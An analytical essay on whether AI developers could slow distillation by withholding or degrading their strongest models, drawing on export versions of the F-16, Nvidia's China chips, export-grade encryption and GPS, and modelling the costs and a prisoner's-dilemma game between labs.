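Buyers held out for the full F-16 because they could see other countries getting it. President Reagan relaxed Carter's policy in 1981, and that autumn his government agreed to sell Pakistan 40 full F-16s. Australian Aviation's *The FX Fighters* predicted that any buyer of the F-16/79 would ask why it had to settle for a "detuned" F-16 when so many others had the full version. Kelly adds that governments came to treat a request for the F-16 as a test of how much Washington valued them. He also suspects that the F-16/79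 served mainly to advertise the F-16, though he admits there is no direct evidence that General Dynamics intended this.

The deliberate weakening can't fully explain the lack of buyers. Northrop's competing F-20 was an improved F-5 rather than a weakened aircraft, and it also found no buyers after the company had spent about $1 billion on it. Both aircraft lost to the F-16. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that foreign customers by then accounted for 90% of an $11 billion backlog of F-16 orders.

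Congress blocked all foreign sales of the F-22, a later and more advanced fighter. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (2013) states that every annual defence spending act since fiscal year 1998 had barred the use of its funds to approve such sales. Japan still wanted the aircraft, and a weaker export version looked like a possible compromise. But in November 2008 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the ban prevented the Air Force from even studying which parts would have to change.

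Modifying the F-22 for export would also have been expensive. General Norton Schwartz, then head of the Air Force, said the plane, unlike the newer F-35, "was not designed from the outset to be exported", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan*. The Air Force stopped buying F-22s at 187, and Japan chose the F-35 in December 2011.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In 2022 the US government restricted exports of the best AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with versions that stayed just within the rules. The A800 and H800 kept most of the computing speed that AI training needs but exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the H800's connection speed as 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900 in the H100.

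This matters because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which must keep exchanging results. Moving the same data at the lower speed takes 2.25 times as long. If an H100 system spends a share $c$ of its time on these exchanges, and does nothing else meanwhile, then

$$\frac{\text{training time on H800s}}{\text{training time on H100s}} = (1-c) + 2.25\,c = 1 + 1.25\,c$$

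With $c$ at 20%, training takes 25% longer. Reducing $c$ to 5% cuts the slowdown to about 6%, and engineers can cut it further by having the chips calculate while data is in transit.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers trained the model on 2,048 H800s. They avoided tensor parallelism, a way of splitting single calculations between chips that depends on fast connections, and wrote their own software to move data efficiently. They also gave each eight-chip server eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost connection speed. DeepSeek did not report how long the same training would have taken on H100s, so the remaining slowdown is unknown. But the restriction did not stop a skilled buyer from training a strong model, and DeepSeek published methods that other owners of H800s could use to do the same.

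After the US tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which had much less computing speed. The US restricted that chip in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. Three months later, officials assured the company that it would get licences, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). Northrop had likewise lost its investment in a product designed to fit a rule when the rule changed.

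In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a full-strength chip from an older generation. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have hoped this would slow China's efforts to make its own chips while keeping the American lead. China already had a partial substitute. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examines how well a Huawei system suits DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek ran on H800s.

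By then Beijing had become the main obstacle. The US cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they held off, on their government's advice. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Beijing reportedly feared that the chips could contain hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through the United States on their way to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes about 600,000 of the chips waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

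On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the same generation there in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the day before Nvidia's announcement, the US government had moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access.

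### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s the US government limited how strong the encryption exported by American companies could be. Software for foreign customers used 512-bit keys, which a well-equipped agency could just about break at the time. The policy hurt the companies it regulated. According to Naked Security, a blog run by the security company Sophos, American firms imported unrestricted encryption software from abroad.

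The US dropped the limits in about 2000, but many widely used software toolkits kept the code for the weak keys. In 2015 researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker force modern browsers and servers to use those keys. Virus Bulletin's *Weak keys and prime reuse make Diffie-Hellman implementations vulnerable* (2015) traces both flaws to the 1990s export rules. FREAK exploited short keys in RSA, a common encryption method, and Logjam exploited them in Diffie–Hellman, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can read.

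In Diffie–Hellman, a browser and a server share a large prime number $p$ and another number $g$. The browser picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$, the server picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b$, and each then calculates the same key:

$$(g^b)^a \equiv (g^a)^b \equiv g^{ab} \pmod p$$

An eavesdropper sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ but needs $a$ or $b$ to get the key. Researchers can find these when $p is 512 bits long, but nobody has an efficient way to do so when $p$ is well chosen and large enough.

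The Logjam attacker sits between the browser and the server and edits the browser's opening message to request only export-grade encryption. The server sends back a signed reply containing a 512-bit prime. The browser accepts it, even though it never requested weak encryption, because the reply looks like a normal one with a short prime. The attacker then works out the key.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) showed that this was practical. Most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on the prime $p$, and a great many servers used the same one. After doing that computation for the most common prime, the researchers could attack connections to 80% of the servers that still supported the export mode. The weakness was meant for foreigners, but some 15 years after the policy ended it also endangered Americans.

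### GPS

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let civilians use it, but deliberately added an error to the public signal that military receivers could remove. This feature, called Selective Availability, was meant to deny enemies precise navigation.

Civilians found a way to correct much of the error. A station at a known location can measure the error in the GPS signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers, and the US Coast Guard itself offered this service to ships. Degrading the signal also did more harm as the number of users grew. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put that number at more than 4 million and projected that the market for GPS applications would double from $8 billion over the next three years.

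The US government stopped adding error to civilian GPS signals at the end of 1 May 2000, which made civilian positions up to ten times more accurate. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, cited threat assessments that found the change would have "minimal impact on national security". The military had also shown that it could deny GPS signals regionally, so it no longer needed to degrade them worldwide. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add this error, according to its page *Selective Availability*.

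### When a downgrade works

These cases suggest that a downgrade succeeds when the maker can separate the part it withholds from the rest of the product, the buyer can't restore that part, nobody else sells something better, and the seller can tell which buyers should get which version.

| Product | What the maker cut | Could buyers restore it? | Could they get something better? | Could the seller tell buyers apart? |
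|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72M | Armour | Hardly | Many could not | Yes, it sold to governments |
| F-16/79 | Engine power | No | Yes, the full F-16 | Yes, but it kept making exceptions |
| H800 | Connections between chips | Partly, with clever software | Not legally | Partly, because of smuggling |
| Export-grade encryption | Key length | Yes, by replacing the software | Yes, from foreign suppliers | No, one program often served everyone |
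| Public GPS signal | Accuracy | Partly, near a correction station | Nothing as dependable | Yes, military receivers held keys |

A developer worried about copying can't easily weaken a model for distillers without also weakening it for paying customers. Both want good reasoning and coding, so a model that lacked those skills would have few buyers. The developer can instead offer a smaller model that is somewhat worse at everything, which is closer to the F-16/79 than to the H800. A developer worried about misuse can restrict a narrower set of capabilities. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying system, with a degraded service for the public on certain topics, much as the public got a degraded GPS signal before 2000.

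A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has more control than a tank exporter had, because customers can't refit the model. But customers can make up for a weaker model by using it more. A model that solves a programming task 40% of the time will solve it at least once in three independent attempts about 78% of the time. If the customer can test the answers automatically, those three attempts are more likely to produce a working solution than a single attempt by a model with a 70% success rate. They can also be cheaper. OpenAI charges a fifth as much per token for GPT-6.1 Sol as for Astra, so three Sol attempts would cost less than one Astra attempt if each used the same number of tokens. Repeated attempts don't help with problems the weaker model never solves.

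Limited competition is probably the hardest condition to meet. The F-16/79 failed when buyers could wait for a better aircraft, and AI customers can switch suppliers far more easily than air forces can. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on sale, a developer selling a noticeably weaker model would have had little to offer customers.

Arms exporters had a few dozen possible customers, all of them governments, and Nvidia's H200 licences covered only ten companies. An AI developer has far more customers and often doesn't know who they are, as the order on Fable 5 showed. Releasing a weaker public model reduces this problem, because a distiller who opens a false account gets only the weaker model's answers. The developer then needs to check only the customers who receive the full version.

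The encryption case is also a warning against weakening products that everyone's safety depends on. If a developer makes its public model bad at spotting software flaws to frustrate hackers, programmers who rely on that model will miss more flaws in their own work. Some of that software will be used in the developer's own country.

### Where the comparison fails

A crew can drive a T-72M, the export version of the Soviet T-72 tank, for twenty years without learning how to make better armour. But rivals can train a competing model on an AI model's answers, so a developer releasing a weaker model has to consider how much those answers could improve rivals' models, as well as what the weaker model can do.

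Countries have long learned from foreign weapons by taking them apart. The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber almost exactly, as the Tu-4, after several made emergency landings on its territory in 1944. The risk of such copying gives exporters one reason to leave out their best parts. Copying a weapon also requires factories and skilled staff, much as distilling an AI model (training another model on its outputs) requires chips and a decent model to start from. In both cases, a weaker export version limits what others can copy, because they can't measure armour that isn't on the tank or collect correct answers to problems the weaker model can't solve.

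The reply narrows the difference but does not remove it. Engineers learn most of what they can from the first few tanks they dismantle, and must still work out how to manufacture each part. Someone distilling a model can keep learning from further answers. Limiting the number of answers can therefore do much more to prevent copying than limiting the number of tanks, which does little once a buyer has one to study.

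Removing one skill from a model is also harder than slowing the connections on a chip. Nvidia could reduce the H800's connection speed while keeping most of its computing speed. A language model has no separate component for hacking, and finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Training a model to do badly at one task may damage related skills, or may only hide the ability until someone finds the right prompt. Filters leave the model intact but also catch harmless requests, as Anthropic found when it tightened Fable 5's safeguards in June.

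Some machines are also hard to weaken once they have been designed, which is why a weaker F-22 would have cost so much. The F-35's designers avoided this problem by planning for export from the start. An AI developer could similarly decide before training which material to leave out of the public version's training data, but it would then have to pay for two training runs instead of one.

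## What withholding costs the developer

A developer that withholds its best model gives up the profit from selling it. It may also lose customers to competitors, usage data that would improve its next model, investors' confidence, and some of its standing with the public and potential recruits. In return, rivals take longer to catch up, so the decision depends on how much that extra time is worth.

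### The price of an added month

Let $g$ be the months of lead that withholding adds and $V$ the value of each to the developer. Let $W$ be the number of months it withholds the model and $c$ the profit it forgoes in each of them. Withholding pays if

$$gV > Wc$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer withholds a model for three months, forgoes $1 billion a month and gains one month of lead. The delay costs $3 billion, so the added month must be worth at least that much for the developer to break even. If the same delay added three months of lead, each month would need to be worth only $1 billion. If the follower would have caught up just as quickly without the model's outputs, the delay adds no lead and the developer can't recover the $3 billion.

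The value of the added month can't come from selling the model. In the earlier example, where the follower could match the leader on its own in seven months, a three-month delay cuts the time the leader has to sell the better model from four months to two. Against a slower follower, the delay may not shorten those four months, but it never lengthens them. $V$ must therefore come from the developer's private use of the model, such as for research or building products, or from a public benefit that doesn't appear in its accounts.

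### Lost sales

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, gives a sense of scale for $c$. The company took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). About $17 billion of this came in the third quarter (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge*, 2026). That is roughly $5.7 billion a month, so the $1 billion in the example would be about 18% of Anthropic's monthly sales.

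TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the last quarter, or at least $4.5 billion a month. Delaying a new model would cost Anthropic only part of that, because many customers would keep paying for an older one. Losing about 22% of that revenue would cost $1 billion a month. The 80% also includes Anthropic's cheaper models, so withholding only the strongest would cost less.

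In the short run, nearly all the lost revenue would be lost profit. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use, while many of its computing costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December under one set of contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But a developer can use the chips that would have run the withheld model for research or to serve other customers. A developer that already turns customers away for lack of chips might lose little income by keeping its largest model off the market.

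OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not published accounts of this kind. An anonymous source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that the company expected $70 billion by year-end, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, so $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month. OpenAI reportedly told investors that growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that selling its best model raised revenue. But OpenAI was trying to raise money from those investors, and it had also increased usage by cutting prices on cheaper models.

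### Anthropic's growth while it restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for most of the second quarter of 2026, and the company's sales still more than doubled. The table shows sales for the first two quarters, calculated from the half-year total of $16.3 billion and the growth rate reported by TechCentral.ie.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Public access to a Mythos-class model |
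|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | – | None |
| Second | about $11.6 billion | 145% | Three days in June |
| Third | about $17.0 billion | 47% | From 1 July |

Anthropic's sales grew faster while the public could not buy its strongest model than after it could. Withholding may still have reduced sales, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold if it had released Mythos Preview in April. It had other new models to sell, and demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, was rising quickly. Customers also could not buy an equally good model elsewhere, and Anthropic expected competitors to need another 6 to 12 months to build one.

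*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi, attributes the slower third quarter mainly to Claude's quality compared with rival models. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, Anthropic's main line below Fable, and GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Zvi also cites Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, which made Fable hard for some businesses to accept, and a possible summer dip in demand. If he is right, a developer's sales suffer within months when a competitor's product looks better. A developer that withholds its best model while others sell theirs would be choosing to put itself in that position.

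The June suspension of Fable 5, when Anthropic had to take the model away from paying customers for 19 days, offers only limited evidence of what withholding costs. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the prospectus describes the suspension as a risk that could recur, last longer or spread to other models, but gives no figure for lost sales or departing customers. The loss was probably small next to the quarter's $11.6 billion. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for most businesses to depend on it, and Anthropic had planned to include it in subscriptions for the first two weeks anyway. Its other models stayed available throughout. The same interruption after a year of use could cost far more.

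### Customers who leave

A customer that switches to a competitor during a delay may not come back afterward. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). The five paid an average of about $185 million a month each, so losing one of them for a year would cost Anthropic about $2.2 billion in revenue.

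The test needs another term, $L$, for profit that the developer loses after the delay is over:

$$gV > Wc + L$$

With $L$ at $2.2 billion, the added month of lead in the example would have to be worth $5.2 billion instead of $3 billion. (This treats all the lost revenue as lost profit, so it is somewhat too high for a loss that lasts a year.)

When customers leave, the developer can also lose the future growth in their spending. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that a group of customers who together spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who left. That growth is unlikely to last long, but while it does, losing a small customer early costs the developer much more than that customer's current bill.

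Customers move easily between models. On Vercel, a platform that lets programmers send requests to many different models, open-weight models handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August, TechCentral.ie reports. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Programmers apparently send routine work to cheap models and pay Anthropic's prices for harder work, which a developer gives up when it withholds its best model.

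### Usage data, reputation and recruitment

Developers learn from watching people use their models. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that real use is the most powerful source of material for reinforcement learning, and that this partly explains why developers subsidise subscriptions. It cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of tokens for Claude, or $14,000 worth for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Those values presumably use list prices, which are higher than the cost of running the models, and few subscribers will use their whole allowance. The subsidy is still large, and winning users from competitors is another reason to pay it.

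A developer that sells only its older model still gets plenty of data, but it doesn't see people attempt tasks that only the new model can do. Its own staff can attempt some of those tasks, but they mostly write software and do research, so their use would reveal little about how the model handles, for example, a hospital's paperwork. For Anthropic's top models, the loss is smaller than Stratechery suggests if the company keeps its promise not to train on the prompts and answers it stores. Stratechery expects Anthropic to break that promise eventually because the data is so valuable.

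Individual users also bring in business customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls these users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home press their employers to buy it. A developer that gives access only to vetted companies keeps some sales but loses this free advertising.

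Even a narrow restriction can damage a developer's reputation if it looks aimed at competitors. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to make the model's answers worse for people building frontier language models without telling them, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Stratechery describes this as the most controversial part of the launch, and Anthropic soon changed the policy so that an older model answers those requests and the user is told. Much of the anger was about the secrecy. A developer that openly withheld a model would avoid that complaint but would restrict far more than 0.03% of its traffic.

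Withholding a model could help or hurt recruitment. Stratechery credits Anthropic's success in hiring to its reputation for taking danger seriously, and says OpenAI lost a great deal of talent to Anthropic. Withholding a dangerous model fits that reputation and might attract researchers, but they would have no such reason to join a company that withholds a safe model to protect its profits. Those who want people to use their work might prefer a company that releases it.

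### What Anthropic told investors

According to Zhou, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that others had tried to copy its models, including by systematically querying its API, and that this could make its products less distinctive and let competitors offer similar ones more cheaply. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how much money Anthropic thinks it loses to distillation.

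In its prospectus, Anthropic described restricting access through its trusted access programmes as a way to block misuse, and warned that it might fail to identify which capabilities to restrict. It also acknowledged that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt them, TechCentral.ie reports.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic attributed growth in usage, and so in revenue, to new models. The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Delaying a release for long to prevent copying would be hard to reconcile with that description.

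Investors cut their valuation of Anthropic sharply when its growth slowed. In early October they valued the company at up to $2 trillion, but they lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after it briefed them on its finances, according to The Paypers. This fall of more than $500 billion is far larger than the $3 billion in the example. Adding the two would count the same lost sales twice, because a share price already reflects the profits that investors expect.

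A low share price also costs a company money when it has to sell new shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its share sale in November. If withholding its best model had cut the price by 10%, the company would have raised almost $8 billion less for the same number of shares. OpenAI depends on investors too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion.

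Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to force a release. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models safely, and the shares still closed 17% above the offer price. His promise evidently didn't scare investors away, but it concerned safety, and they may not have expected it to delay many sales.

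### Keeping the model and selling products

The test assumes that a developer earns less by keeping its model internal. Some commentators think it could earn more by using the model to build and sell software that nobody else could match. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) suggested in July that the laboratories could keep their models internal and become something like holding companies for software businesses. Chinese developers would then have nothing to distil, and the government would no longer need to worry about who was using the models.

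Big Technology based the same idea on competition. One or two laboratories with a long lead can charge high prices for access. By July 2026 there were perhaps five to seven laboratories near the top, and several of them could afford to ignore short-term profit. That competition pushes down the price per token, so the profits go to whoever makes the best products or owns the chips. Established software companies are also vulnerable because their products are old and their organisations are slow.

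Falling prices may reduce what a developer gives up by keeping a model internal. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that the cost of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. A model that earns a good margin today may therefore earn very little in a year. However, the newest models lose less of their value, and those are the ones a developer would withhold.

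Stratechery adds that customers find it harder to leave a product than a model. A programmer can switch models by changing a line of code, but a company that runs its daily work through one developer's software has to retrain staff and move its records. The developer also gets better usage data, because it sees the whole task rather than a series of separate requests. Stratechery therefore expected Anthropic to offer more tools for particular kinds of work while restricting the API, and to justify this as a safety measure. As predicted, Anthropic has released more of these tools, such as Claude Security, but it still sells Fable 5.2 to anyone through its API.

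Withholding a model makes financial sense only if exclusive use adds more profit than renting the model out would. The developer can already sell products such as Claude Code or Codex while offering the same model to others, so only the additional product sales from exclusivity count.

The plan also prevents copying only if the products hide most of the text the model writes, as Anthropic's background security tools do with Mythos. Programming assistants show customers most of that text, but they are the laboratories' best-selling products, and Claude Code has been one of the main drivers of Anthropic's growth.

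### Why developers still sell access

Big Technology conceded that keeping models private would probably "demolish" the laboratories' API income just as they were preparing to go public. Anthropic expects usage-based charges to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Some of those charges come from its own products, so it would not lose all of that revenue. But new software businesses take years to build, while API income would begin to fall immediately and the company would still have to pay for computing power.

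A laboratory that kept its strongest model for its own products would turn its clients into competitors. Two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Both have their own AI products and rent computing power to Anthropic. A company in that position would have good reason to move its spending elsewhere if Anthropic kept its best model for products that compete with that company's own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has already urged businesses to build their systems so that they can switch general models without losing what they have learned.

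Nadella also warned that if a few models took all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". Stratechery doubted this, noting that globalisation hollowed out industrial regions despite similar objections, and that Microsoft would be among the losers if a few models did take all the value. Semafor, which raised the idea of holding companies, acknowledged that such companies would have a massive advantage over almost every other business.

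American competition law might restrain such a company, but not easily. Businesses are generally free to choose their customers. But in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the court described that case as close to the limit of liability. A laboratory that stopped renting its best model to software companies it competed with would resemble the ski company, because it too would be ending profitable sales. The software companies would first have to prove that the laboratory had monopoly power, which is difficult while several other laboratories sell similar models. This would become easier if withholding the model helped the laboratory dominate the software companies' markets.

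OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly rejected the idea of keeping the company's best AI internal in July 2026. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview that Big Technology quotes, and he called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". OpenAI's general release of Astra in September was consistent with this. But his statement doesn't bind the company, and OpenAI made money from the release. It would be a harder test if OpenAI had a model that was worth more to it as a private tool than as a product.

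## Why one company cannot withhold alone

A follower copies the best model it can access, whoever sells it. If a developer keeps its strongest model internal while a competitor sells one nearly as good, the follower can train on the competitor's answers instead. The time a developer can gain by withholding alone therefore depends on its lead over competitors. To gain more, it needs them to withhold their strongest models too.

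### How a competitor limits the gain

Suppose a competitor finishes an equally good model $d$ months after the leader and also takes $R$ months to release it. If the leader delays its own release by $W$ months, its lead over the follower becomes

$$\min(R+W+F,\;\;d+R+F,\;\;I)$$

The new middle term is the time the follower needs if it learns from the competitor's model. With the earlier figures of $R=2$, $F=4$ and $I=12$, a normal release gives the leader a six-month lead. If the competitor is one month behind, a delay raises that lead to seven months at most, even if the leader never releases its model. Delaying longer than one month loses the leader more sales without extending its lead.

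Leads at the frontier are short. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Some companies may have overtaken their own earlier models, so a competitor can take longer than seven weeks to overtake the leader.

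Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, but a competitor's model soon showed similar skills. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a widely used hacking benchmark. He also cited a UK government test, published 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network. Such tests cover only part of what a model can do, and Anthropic expected competitors to need several more months to catch up.

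If every American developer withheld its best models, the gain could be larger. The earlier estimate that outputs save Chinese followers one to six months assumes that they lose access to all American models at once. Meserole suggested a bigger effect, telling Congress that distillation helped cut a lead of 12 to 18 months to 4 to 6 months. Epoch AI's figures don't fit that account well, since they show a gap between American and Chinese models that has averaged seven months since 2023 and never exceeded 14.

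### A game between two companies

A simple game shows why companies might not withhold together even if both would benefit. Two companies have equally good new models, and each decides whether to sell or withhold. The invented payoffs below combine profit from sales with the value of staying ahead of followers. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B sells | B withholds |
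|---|---|---|
| A sells | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A withholds | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If companies A and B both sell access to their strongest models, they split the customers, and followers copy the models. If both withhold, they lose sales but keep a longer lead and the private use of their models, which in this example is worth more than the lost sales. If only A withholds, B takes the customers and followers copy B's model, so A gains almost nothing by withholding.

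Company A does better by selling, whether or not B sells. If B sells, A gets 2 by selling and 0 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 4 by selling and 3 by withholding. The same is true of B, so both sell and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if a lone seller gets only 2.5. A company that expects the other to withhold now prefers to withhold too, because 3 is more than 2.5. But it still prefers to sell if it expects the other to sell. Both outcomes are stable, and the problem becomes one of trust. If $p$ is the probability that the other company withholds, withholding is the better choice when

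$$3p > 2.5p + 2(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above 80%. With more companies this is harder, because one seller is enough to supply the followers. A company with four competitors, each deciding independently, would have to be about 95% sure of each one.

Companies also face this choice again with every new model, which makes withholding easier to sustain. In the original game, a company that sells while the other withholds gains 1 immediately, but it loses 1 in each later round if the other responds by selling every later model. Withholding can therefore last if each company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A company that urgently needs cash for chips may value the next round less than that. A company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead may also sell, since it would have little reason to fear retaliation.

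### What changes the payoffs

A company that depends less on selling models has less to gain by selling its strongest ones while others withhold theirs. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses, while Anthropic expects most of its revenue to come from usage-based charges. But a company with other income can afford to undercut its competitors or give models away, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. Joint withholding is stable only if every company prefers it, so it depends on the company most tempted to sell.

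Open-weight developers make joint withholding less attractive. If two companies withhold their best models while Moonshot publishes one almost as good, as it did with Kimi K3 in July, some customers will switch to Moonshot's. In the second version of the game, joint withholding stops being stable once this competition lowers the payoff from withholding together from 3 to below 2.5.

Regulation can make withholding more attractive. Suppose the government adds a fine of 1.5 to the original game for any company that sells such a model. A lone seller then gets 2.5, and two sellers get 0.5 each. This is again a problem of trust, but each company now needs to be only 50% sure that the other will withhold. If the fine is more than 2, withholding is the better choice whatever the other does.

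A rule that binds only one company forces it to withhold alone. The export-control order of June 2026 made Anthropic take Fable 5 off the market while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration, urging it to work with Congress on a legal framework for evaluating frontier models so that companies and customers would "understand the rules of the road". The senators wanted predictable evaluation, not joint withholding, but common rules would at least apply to every competitor.

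### Sharing defences

Companies can cooperate against distillation without giving up sales. OpenAI argued for such cooperation in a letter to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, saying that attackers turn to the least protected provider. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work and described "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). If the later report about GPT-6 Astra is right, Anthropic's restrictions drove Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's less protected models, which is the pattern OpenAI had described.

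The main channel for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. All six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to help each other detect distillation.

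Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, citing CNAS, lists information that AI companies could usefully exchange: signs that identify accounts, the networks that requests come from, patterns of behaviour, and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. Sharing this information might help companies detect a distiller that spreads its requests thinly across several providers.

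Companies had cooperated little by the summer. Meserole said antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Companies probably see more legal risk in countering it because a joint decision to refuse certain customers can look like a boycott. The Forum also doesn't cover the whole industry, since neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to it.

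Just Security argues that legal uncertainty deters companies from sharing security information more than any clear prohibition does. Some sharing is presumably legal already, but a company's lawyers need time to check each case, and researchers often don't bother to ask. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had offered some reassurance. Getting an opinion from either agency often takes months.

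The article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which has a stake in this diagnosis because it drafted a legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the resulting bill. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart. Changing the law would show how much of their reluctance comes from legal concerns, because companies that wanted to cooperate would no longer have a reason to wait.

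Sharing defences should be easier than withholding models jointly, because a company loses no legitimate customers by warning a competitor about a distiller. The company also benefits when the competitor acts on the warning, since a follower that copies either company's model will compete with both. Toner favours sharing threat intelligence partly because it also helps against other kinds of misuse.

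### Government action and China's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign actors, particularly China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that they could release products that seem to match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. That month, the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had issued no guidance on the subject when Just Security's article appeared that summer.

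In July, Kratsios went further, saying that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot denied. Fable 5 had been on sale for a few weeks at most when K3 appeared, so Moonshot would have had little time to use Fable's answers. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the administration was defending open-weight models even as it accused Moonshot. That position lets the government act against particular Chinese companies without restricting free models that many American businesses use.

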